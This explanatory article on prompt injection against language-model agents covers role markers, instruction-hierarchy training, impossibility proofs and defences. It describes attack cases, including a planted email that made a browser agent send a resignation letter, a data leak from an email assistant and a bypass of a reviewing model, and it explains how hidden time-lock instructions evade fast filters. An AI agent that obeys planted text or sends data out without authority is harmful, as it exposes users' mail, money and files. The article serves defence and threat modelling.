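# Prompt injection: why no agent can be certified immune, and how threat models record the gaps that remain

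## What is prompt injection, and why do language models fall for it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker puts an instruction in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. The attacker does not need a password or a conventional software bug. The attack works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, so an attacker can pass off part of that material as an instruction.

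The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model is connected to. A chatbot that falls for planted text prints something wrong, but a language-model agent, which works towards a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop, may go on to forward a file or pay a bill. Nobody can at present honestly certify that this cannot happen with an agent that reads strangers' text and can act on it, such as one with access to a mailbox, because of how the model takes in its input.

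### The agent loop

A language model by itself only continues text. Ordinary software called a harness turns it into an agent by assembling the model's input, running the tools the model calls and applying permissions. Everything the model can take into account at a given moment must fit in its context window, a stretch of text of limited length.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch background documents from a database. The model may reason about what to do. It then writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to give it. The harness sends the call to be executed. The result comes back into the context window, where the model reads it along with everything before it,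 and the cycle starts again.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail. The harness adds her request to the context window after the developer's instructions. The model writes a call to the mail tool, and the harness runs it and adds the three messages it returns to the context window. A colleague has moved a meeting, a supplier has sent an invoice, and a caterer has sent a lunch menu. Below the menu, a line asks any assistant summarising the mailbox to list the menu first. The model may summarise the three messages as Maria asked, or it may follow the caterer's instruction and put the menu first without Maria knowing why.

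Every part of the system was working on the bad day. The mail tool returned exactly what the mailbox held, and the harness passed it to the model unchanged. The caterer's line took effect only when the model generated more text from the accumulated text.

The same kind of attack can do more serious harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical email that leads an agent reviewing an inbox to forward tax documents. It also reports a demonstration against the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. A second model, which OpenAI had trained to search for attacks, planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

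### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The caterer used an indirect prompt injection, since the instruction arrived in content that the agent fetched. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines a direct injection as one in which the attacker is the user and types the malicious text into the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes another indirect injection, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model that scores applications to approve the candidate. The applicant doesn't have access to the scoring system or need it. Wang and colleagues add a third route, the supply chain, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data or with the reference database that an agent consults.

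In indirect injection, an author's authority matters more than their honesty. Untrusted content here means anything the agent reads whose author has no authority to instruct it. An email from Maria's colleague is untrusted even if the colleague is entirely reliable, because only Maria and the developer may tell the assistant what to do.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its maker's rules, usually to obtain an answer it would otherwise refuse. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. The two kinds of attack overlap when a user disguises a message as coming from someone with more authority, such as the developer. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count only those jailbreaks as injections, but they count every hijacking of an agent through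 its tools as an injection.

The term "prompt injection" dates from a September 2022 blog post by the software developer Simon Willison. The early examples were direct injections. In 2023, Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues were the first to study indirect injection, in applications that feed outside content to a model. As agents have spread, researchers have turned to studying them. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 cover indirect injection.

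### The comparison with SQL injection

The word "injection" comes from an older problem called SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed directly into a line of SQL. A visitor named O'Brien can expose the flaw by accident. SQL uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so the database parses the rest of the name as part of the command and stops with an error. An attacker can type valid SQL after the apostrophe instead, and may steal the whole database.

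Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's input separately. The database works out what the command does before it fills the gap, then treats the input only as a value to look up or store, so nothing in the input can alter the command. Because the protection comes from this order of steps, it also covers input that no one has tested.

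David C's point is that a language model offers no place to put such a gap. The model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. In David C's phrase, "there is only ever 'next token'". The difference shows up clearly in symbols. With a parameterised query,

command = parse(template),

and the visitor's input does not appear on the right-hand side at all. With a language model, the next token comes from a probability distribution,

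P(next token | system prompt, user's request, email),

in which the caterer's email stands on the same side of the bar as Maria's request. Nor can the developer simply take it out. A summary that did not depend on the email would not be a summary of it. The model has to let the content shape its output in one way (what the summary reports) and not in another (what the assistant does), and both kinds of influence run through the same calculation.

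SQL injection has been around for nearly thirty years. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010, when websites depended on databases but most had not yet adopted parameterised queries, which prevent it. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query.

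### What role markers and training can do

To help the model tell different sources of text apart, the harness wraps each piece of the context window in role markers, special labels that show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends. Outsiders cannot normally forge these labels, but a label is only one of the cues that affect how the model treats the text.

Ye and colleagues measured how little role markers can affect the way a model represents text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded the words. Since the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on those activations. Next they took 200 real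 conversations and put the users' messages inside tool markers, which is roughly the position of a command in a fetched web page. If markers governed how the model represents text, the classifier should have classified those messages as tool output. Instead, across the four models they examined, it gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and the tool role less than 20 per cent, so the models represented text that sounded like a user's as user text despite the tool markers.

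The same measurements help explain why later instructions in a long system prompt tend to have less effect. The later a token came in the prompt, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding more system markers along the way did not change this.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the model's internals least resembled those for user text to 70 per cent when they most did. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can resist an injection either by registering that the text came from a tool, which would protect it against any wording, or by recognising a kind of attack it saw in training, which protects it only against similar ones. They think today's models mostly do the latter. They tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the largest models distinguish roles better.

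Training can strengthen the markers' influence. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the ranking that the company's models learn, from highest to lowest: system prompt, developer, user, tool output. To teach it, OpenAI generated conversations in which a higher-ranked message contains a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message contains an attempt to make the model break it. A short program checks the reply, and the model earns a reward if it followed the rule. OpenAI kept the rules simple so that a failure would show a mistake about rank rather than difficulty in following a complicated instruction. It also guarded against models learning to refuse everything, a shortcut they readily find.

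The training raised the model's scores on ten of twelve tests of whether it respects the ranking, in one case from 0.76 to 0.91. Only one score reached 1.00, and the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Resistance to malicious text in tool outputs, which the company tested separately, also improved. However, a measure of how well people liked the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

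Training adjusts the model's weights so that, after a sequence like Maria's, the model is less likely to obey the caterer. The email still enters the calculation, and no code stops it from influencing the next tool call. In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested an early model with hierarchy training and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary", as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Models have become far harder to fool since then. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) puts the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.05 per cent against direct injections from the company's automated attacker, though TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives 3.77 per cent for indirect ones. Rehberger's conclusion still holds, because training makes a successful injection less likely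 but does not rule it out.

### What the NCSC and OpenAI concluded

In the NCSC post of December 2025, David C writes that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, which is hard to dispute. The claim that they never will is a forecast and deserves less confidence. He mostly words it as a forecast, writing that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers mitigated SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of an outsider who lacks them. David C doubts that the model can be repaired the way ordinary confused deputies can, so he turns to limiting what it can do.

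Designers should focus mainly on safeguards that constrain the system's actions without depending on a model's judgement. One rule of thumb, which David C credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should keep only the privileges that party would have. An assistant reading mail from a stranger would then have only the powers one would give that stranger. Marking external content as data is worth doing because it makes attacks harder. Filters for known malicious phrases are much less useful, since an attacker can always rephrase. Operators should log tool calls, especially failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Buyers should be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

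Two weeks later OpenAI reached much the same view about its own browser agent. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". In response, the company repeatedly finds attacks with its automated attacker, trains the agent against them and repairs the safeguards around it. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where the task allows, to read confirmation requests carefully before approving them, and to give narrow instructions instead of general permission to handle the inbox. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes outside experts who went a little further and called the risks "a feature not a bug".

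By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on containment. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, and that spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the clerk, so the firm caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a human in the agent's position would work under.

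Neither body has withdrawn its judgement. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework, though it does not revisit whether prompt injection can be cured. Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and partner agencies including the NCSC suggests that organisations also consider solutions other than an agent for repetitive tasks. In June, Ariel Fogel of the software-security organisation OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, said that no vendor "can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay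 accountable when their AI agents fail*).

Some people are optimistic about stopping prompt injection, most visibly at Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that seem to come from hostile content. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most plans and published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, suggested that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's term for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, writes that he would "love to believe" the claim but wants more independent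 confirmation, and he distrusts, on principle, any safeguard that is itself a language model. Later that month Rehberger got malicious code past auto mode by a related method, which Willison agreed was not prompt injection in the strict sense.

OpenAI also expects progress, up to a point. It thinks a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a person does. That would be valuable but not a guarantee, since people fall for scams. Ye and colleagues come closest to describing a real fix, which would be a model whose internal representations preserve the difference between roles. They list how to build one as an open question.

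### What "immune" would mean

Much of the disagreement fades once the claim is exact. Let X be the set of all texts that an attacker could place in front of the agent through any channel that it reads, and let B be a list of outcomes that the system must never produce without its user's authority, such as private mail reaching a stranger. The agent is immune with respect to B if, whatever the user has asked for,

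P(an outcome in B | x) = 0 for every x in X.

The definition refers to outcomes rather than influence because the agent must be influenced by what it reads to do its work. It also covers every x, while tests can try only some of them. Willison describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to a test assistant to try to extract a secret, and nobody succeeded. This is good evidence that the assistant was hard to fool, but it doesn't show that every possible email would fail. If a model distinguishes 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible emails of 200 tokens each, and the next attacker may be more skilled than the last.

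The size of X alone does not rule out a guarantee of safety. A website visitor can type just as many strings, and a parameterised query is safe against all of them because programmers can reason about the database's code without trying each string. The real obstacle is that nobody has a similar argument for a language model that reads free text. Whether one could exist is a separate mathematical question.

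An agent is trivially immune if it reads no untrusted content, so that X is empty, or if it can do nothing harmful, so that no text can bring about an outcome in B. OpenAI's analysis of sources and sinks rests on the same observation. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If either is missing, the attack fails even if the model is easily fooled.

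It is easy to think a sink, meaning a route for data to leave the system, has been removed when one remains. An assistant that only summarises mail can appear to have none. In January 2026 Willison reported that one such email product, Superhuman AI, had leaked data. When asked to summarise recent mail, it followed an injection in one message and sent an outsider the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. The data could leave because of a rule about which sites the application could load images from. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly, but anyone who had checked only the model and its list of tools would have missed it.

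Security engineers record what a system protects, from whom, by what means and under which assumptions in a document called a threat model. For Maria's assistant, it would name her mail as the thing to protect and anyone who can write to her as a possible attacker. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, as when the caterer's message enters the context window. An invariant is a property that must hold in every state of the system, such as "no message leaves without Maria's approval". Ordinary code can enforce that invariant, but nobody knows how to enforce "the model never follows a stranger's instruction". Residual risk is the risk that remains once the protections listed in the threat model are in place. David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and adds that a language model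 may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

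## Is there a proof that no defence can be complete?

Several researchers have published proofs that particular kinds of defence against prompt injection must fail in some cases. Each proof rests on its own assumptions, and none covers every defence. In particular, none rules out an agent that stays safe by refusing many requests. The better arguments support the narrower conclusion that a defence can rarely stop every attack and also leave the agent as useful as before.

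The two most directly relevant arguments are from spring 2026. One is about software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them, and the other is about agents that must act on claims they cannot check.

### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, meaning a program that rewrites each prompt on its way to the model. An ideal wrapper would turn dangerous prompts into harmless ones and leave the rest alone. They proved that if the possible prompts form a connected space, no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

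- It is continuous, so similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so every safe prompt comes out exactly as it went in.
- It is complete, so every prompt is safe after rewriting.

"Safe" refers to a score, f(x), for how far the model's response to a prompt x strays from acceptable behaviour. The designer picks a threshold τ. A prompt is safe if its score is below τ, unsafe if its score is above τ, and on the boundary if its score equals τ. The score has to be continuous as well. If D(x) stands for the rewritten prompt, preserving utility means

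D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ,

and completeness means

f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

A connected space is in one piece, like the line from 0 to 1. Two isolated points do not form a connected space, because there is a gap between them.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1, its score is that number, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. As these prompts approach 0.5, so do their rewrites, so a continuous wrapper must also leave 0.5 unchanged. That prompt's score is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

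The general proof works the same way. Because the wrapper is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it also leaves every limit of safe prompts unchanged. At least one such limit lies outside the safe region, since otherwise the safe prompts would be separated from the rest and the space would not be connected. That prompt's score cannot be above τ, because it is a limit of scores below τ, and it cannot be below τ, because the prompt would then be safe. So its score is exactly τ, and the wrapper leaves the prompt unchanged.

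Bhatt and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the theorem is correct. They also showed that a designer who gives up any one of the conditions can meet the rest. For example, a wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same harmless sentence is continuous and complete but useless.

### What one boundary point amounts to

The theorem guarantees only one prompt that the wrapper fails to make safe, and that prompt is exactly at the threshold. On the line, a wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send any other x to 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This wrapper is continuous, preserves utility and makes every prompt safe except 0.5. An attacker would have to submit exactly that prompt, and would get only a borderline response.

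A designer can remove even this exception by being slightly stricter than necessary. If responses become harmful only at 0.5, the designer can set the threshold at 0.49 and cap every prompt's score there, so that even the highest-scoring prompt to reach the model is harmless. The wrapper then also alters a few harmless prompts that score between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues similarly advise choosing the threshold so that the model's behaviour at the boundary is benign, such as a polite refusal, and they accept that their theorem then still holds but has no harmful consequence.

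They also proved a version that allows for this compromise. If the wrapper may change the scores of safe prompts by up to ε, some boundary prompt still scores at least τ − ε after wrapping. A designer who tolerates small changes to safe prompts may therefore gain a small margin of safety at the boundary.

The Lipschitz extension is meant to show that the trouble spreads beyond a single point. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast something can change. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the wrapper stretches the distance between any two prompts by a factor of at most K. Let z be the boundary prompt that the wrapper leaves alone, and let x be a prompt at distance d from it. The wrapper keeps x within K·d of z, so the score after rewriting cannot fall far below the threshold:

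f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·d.

On the line, L is 1, and K is 1 for the wrapper that sends x to 1 − x. The prompt at 0.6 is 0.1 from the boundary, so its score after rewriting must be at least 0.4. It is exactly 0.4, which is safe. The extension limits how wide a safety margin the wrapper can create near the boundary, which matters if the scores are inaccurate, but it does not show that any of these nearby prompts remains unsafe.

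A further theorem does give a whole region of unsafe prompts, under a stronger condition. Let ℓ be the most that the score changes per unit of distance along the moves that this particular wrapper makes. The wrapper moves x by at most (K + 1)·d, so it can lower the score by at most ℓ·(K + 1)·d. Any prompt that starts out higher than that above the threshold stays unsafe:

if f(x) > τ + ℓ·(K + 1)·d, then f(D(x)) > τ.

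No prompt on the line meets this condition. The score changes by exactly the distance moved, so ℓ is 1 for any wrapper that moves anything, and no prompt can be more than K + 1 times its own distance above the threshold. The condition requires a score that rises more steeply in some direction than in the directions in which the wrapper moves prompts. The theorem therefore identifies a weakness in certain wrappers but doesn't show that every wrapper has it.

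Bhatt and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid that varied how indirectly a prompt asks for something unsafe and how much it invokes authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They first tested a "wrapper" that did nothing. The theorem correctly predicted that all 66 would stay unsafe, but this result is not very informative. They then built a wrapper that moved prompts almost along the score's contour lines, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the score fell fastest. The theorem correctly predicted that three cells would stay unsafe.

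They also tried discontinuous wrappers, which could jump from cell to cell. A wrapper that could move a prompt by one step on the grid left 55 cells unsafe. With three steps it left 29, and with eight it left none. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only continuous wrappers, but it shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on continuity.

### Discrete text and systems that refuse

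Real text does not form a connected space, because no prompt lies halfway between two prompts that differ by a single letter. Bhatt and colleagues answer this objection in two ways.

Their first answer is that any finite set of measured scores fits onto a continuous surface, and the trilemma holds for every surface that fits. This is true, but the boundary point may then fall between real prompts. Suppose the only prompts on the line are at the multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1, except 0.5. The theorem still produces a boundary point at 0.5, where there is no prompt.

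Bhatt and colleagues also proved a result for finite sets of prompts that does not depend on continuity. A complete wrapper must turn an unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt v. If it also preserves utility, it must leave v unchanged, so u and v both come out as v. Such a wrapper therefore merges different prompts, which loses information. This is a mild restriction, since a designer who replaces dangerous prompts with harmless ones wants them merged. Bhatt and colleagues describe the merging as the way such a defence works, not as a fault in it. It does affect logging, because software that looks for attacks has to receive each prompt before the wrapper rewrites it.

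Refusal avoids the trilemma more simply. A filter that passes every prompt below 0.5 and refuses the rest preserves utility and is complete, but it isn't continuous, because it jumps at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues use nearly the same example, a wrapper that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0, to show that their theorem needs continuity. They state that the theorem does not apply to blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on the model's output, human review, safety training or changes to the model's architecture. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the defences developers use, including OpenAI's training and confirmation requests and the separate model that reviews Claude Code's actions.

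The paper extends the theorem to long conversations, to wrappers that act at random and to chains of tools. The last extension is the least convincing for agents because it applies only if the whole chain returns every safe input unchanged, whereas a mail tool given a search request is supposed to return mail.

So the trilemma is a correct theorem about a narrow class of defences. It also assumes that each prompt has a fixed score, which the wrapper's designer could in principle know. In practice, a filter may be unable to work out which prompts are dangerous, and sometimes the text alone does not determine whether a prompt is dangerous.

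### Claims that the agent cannot check

Suppose Maria's assistant receives an email from a supplier with an invoice and a note saying she approved the payment last week. The assistant should pay if she did, but the same email is an attack if she didn't, so no score based on the email alone can separate the two cases.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to the usual picture of prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data. They base their argument on cases such as an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command for a filter to find, and the request is legitimate only if the approval is real. A system that ignores all such statements will also ignore true ones.

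They describe these cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Which norm applies depends on five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for passing it on, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

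Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five headings to an agent's actions. In Maria's case, the supplier makes the request, the supplier's bank account receives the money, Maria's firm is the party whose interests are at stake, and the action is a payment. The transmission principle is that Maria must have approved the payment. For any of these headings, an attacker can supply a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An attacker can also influence the agent's judgement without falsifying any of these values, for example by writing that an important client will leave unless someone replies today.

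Their formal result is short. Take two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has set it up. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. Because it sees the same thing both times, p is the same in both situations. The agent carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, and

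p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. A more intelligent model would do no better, since the information it needs is missing.

One of the theorem's two errors can be much more serious than the other. Suppose that one in a hundred such invoices is fraudulent, and that paying a fraudster costs Maria's firm 500 times as much as delaying an honest supplier. If one delay costs one unit, paying every invoice costs an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 units per invoice, while blocking every invoice costs 0.99 units, so blocking is better. If fraud cost only 50 times as much as a delay, paying would cost 0.5 units and would be better. A firm can choose which error to accept, and an agent that always blocks will never pay a fraudster.

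### Why the argument is informal

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their broader argument informal because mathematics can establish only part of it. A proof can show what follows when an agent cannot tell two situations apart, but it cannot determine which social norm makes an action appropriate. The theorem also does not show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, since that depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This forecast is plausible but not proven, so the "may" in their title is appropriate.

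The limit also applies to people, since a clerk who receives the same email and can't reach Maria has the same problem. Firms have long handled it by making clerks check, and there are three ways to do the same for an agent.

The agent can check the claim through a separate channel, for example by looking for the approval in the firm's accounting system, which the supplier cannot edit. The two situations then no longer look alike, and the theorem does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but point out that each kind of check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. A digital signature, for example, can confirm who sent an email but not whether a client is really about to leave.

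The agent can ask the user. Maria knows whether she approved the invoice, so her answer settles the question if she reads the request carefully. But the agent then depends on her, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's conclusion is specifically about agents that work alone.

The user can also narrow the task. If Maria asks only for a summary and has ruled out payments, paying is never appropriate. The theorem applies only when an action is right in one situation and wrong in another, so it does not apply here. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a version of this with 100 email threads in which a colleague asked the agent to do one thing it was allowed to do and to send an outsider a message, which it was not allowed to do. When the user had only described what was allowed, GPT-5.2 sent the forbidden message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When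 the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

Examples of legitimate past requests also helped. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30 per cent of requests that went beyond its remit when it had no history, but 7 per cent after a run of legitimate requests. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36 to 24.5 per cent.

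Much of this evidence shows that models make avoidable mistakes, not that success is impossible. In the largest experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply; in the other, it said that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to either. Llama 3.3 70B replied to about half of the emails. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to more than 85 per cent. Yet the user's request contained the information needed to get every case right.

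The same is partly true of their most striking figure. A second model revised the emails for up to 15 rounds, in three separate attempts per scenario. The revised emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original emails. The successful emails mostly contained false evidence of the user's permission. The harness can identify which messages came from the user, so a rule that accepted permission only from those messages would have stopped them. It would also have ignored real permission that the user had given by email, which is an example of the theorem's trade-off.

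### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter that refuses dangerous prompts avoids the trilemma only if it can recognise them. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a filter that uses little compute cannot always recognise such prompts. They write about jailbreaks and harmful answers, but a filter that screens an agent's incoming mail has a similar problem.

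The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to open, however many processors work on it. In a design from 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, and the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

where r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must square a number t times, one after another. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker needs a few thousand multiplications for an n of typical size.

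Software that generates ordinary prompts uses random numbers to choose each word. Ball and colleagues showed that a puzzle whose solution reveals an instruction can replace those numbers and look just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. A model built for the purpose can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, and it can block such prompts only by blocking harmless ones too.

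The proof depends on that specially built model. The theorem shows that for every honest model someone could build a malicious variant that behaves normally on ordinary prompts and that no fast filter can protect. It doesn't show that any given model in use is open to this attack, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that the model's behaviour may be contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body such as a regulator cannot see inside a model, so its filter would have to work for every possible model, including a malicious one. This is a good reason for auditors to demand access to a model's internals, but the argument matters less to a company that trained its own model and has no reason to suspect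 it.

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two real filters, both much smaller than a leading model. Llama Guard let through 34 per cent of the prompts and ShieldGemma 79 per cent. When the prompts were encoded in ways a model could decode, Llama Guard let through 66 to 88 per cent. This supports the general idea that an attacker can exploit a filter's limited computing power, though the encodings were far simpler than time-lock puzzles.

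The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would make little sense, because anyone who trusted it could use it in place of the model. But they overlook that an agent's filter may see less untrusted text than the model does and has only one decision to make.

Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters on a model's output, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result requires a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can measure, such as the long-run effects of a business plan. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Harm from an agent's actions is often easy to recognise. For example, ordinary code can check whether an email is addressed to someone outside the firm, whatever cryptographic puzzle the text contains.

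Allowing a program to refuse can also make a guarantee possible. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that may answer "I do not know" can be right or abstain on nearly all adversarial inputs while rarely abstaining on honest ones. The proof assumes that the correct way of sorting belongs to a known family of limited complexity. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for deciding whether an email is an attack.

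### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, draws the much broader conclusion that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of rules can establish every truth of mathematics. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust.

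The proof does not rule out a complete defence. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". For any n, this is true of infinitely many prompts, because there are only finitely many short programs. Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for some x. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print x. For large n, that program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement that was proved. So for large n the checker cannot prove any of these statements, although many are true.

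But a filter can decide whether to block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The prompts in the proof all come from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocked everything would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and no attack would get past it. The gap in the proof is clearer if prompts have a maximum length, because a finite list could then in principle record the right decision for every prompt. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and plan for recovery is sensible without the theorem. Neither this proof nor the trilemma seems to have drawn a published critique.

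There are also proofs of security. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains one for agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. If, at the first untrusted read, the system permanently withdraws the tools that an attacker could exploit, the agent is secure relative to a reference agent, under stated assumptions about how the model obeys injections. The result does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as Maria's assistant.

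| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence trilemma | Prompts form a connected space and scores vary continuously | A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt alone and makes every prompt strictly safe | Refusing prompts, a slightly stricter threshold, training, output checks, human review |
| Contextual-integrity argument | Two situations look identical to the agent, and the action is right in only one | A policy that avoids both carrying out the attack and blocking the legitimate request | Always blocking, checking the claim elsewhere, asking the user, narrowing the task |
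| Cryptographic result on input filters | Time-lock puzzles exist and the filter is much faster than the model | A fast filter that works for every possible model, including malicious ones | Filters as powerful as the model, access to the model's internals, protection of a particular honest model |
| Cryptographic result on output filters | Time-lock puzzles exist and the filter cannot measure the harm | An efficient filter that catches every harmful output | Checks for outcomes that code can recognise, such as mail to an outsider |
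| Argument from Gödel's theorem | A checker works by verifying proofs | A checker that can prove every true statement about the length of programs | Any filter, since the proof does not show that an attack gets through |

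## How do defences fare against attackers who adapt?

The proofs don't show how often real attacks succeed, so researchers have to test that by experiment. They have usually tested defences against fixed lists of known attacks, and many defences stopped almost all of them. When researchers later retested some of these defences against people who knew how the defences worked and set out to beat them, most of the defences failed.

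### Why a fixed list flatters a defence

Researchers summarise tests of a defence with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. A static test uses a list of attacks written beforehand. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack in response.

Static and adaptive tests measure different quantities. Let s(x) be the probability that a text x succeeds against the defended agent. A static test with a list L of N texts estimates an average,

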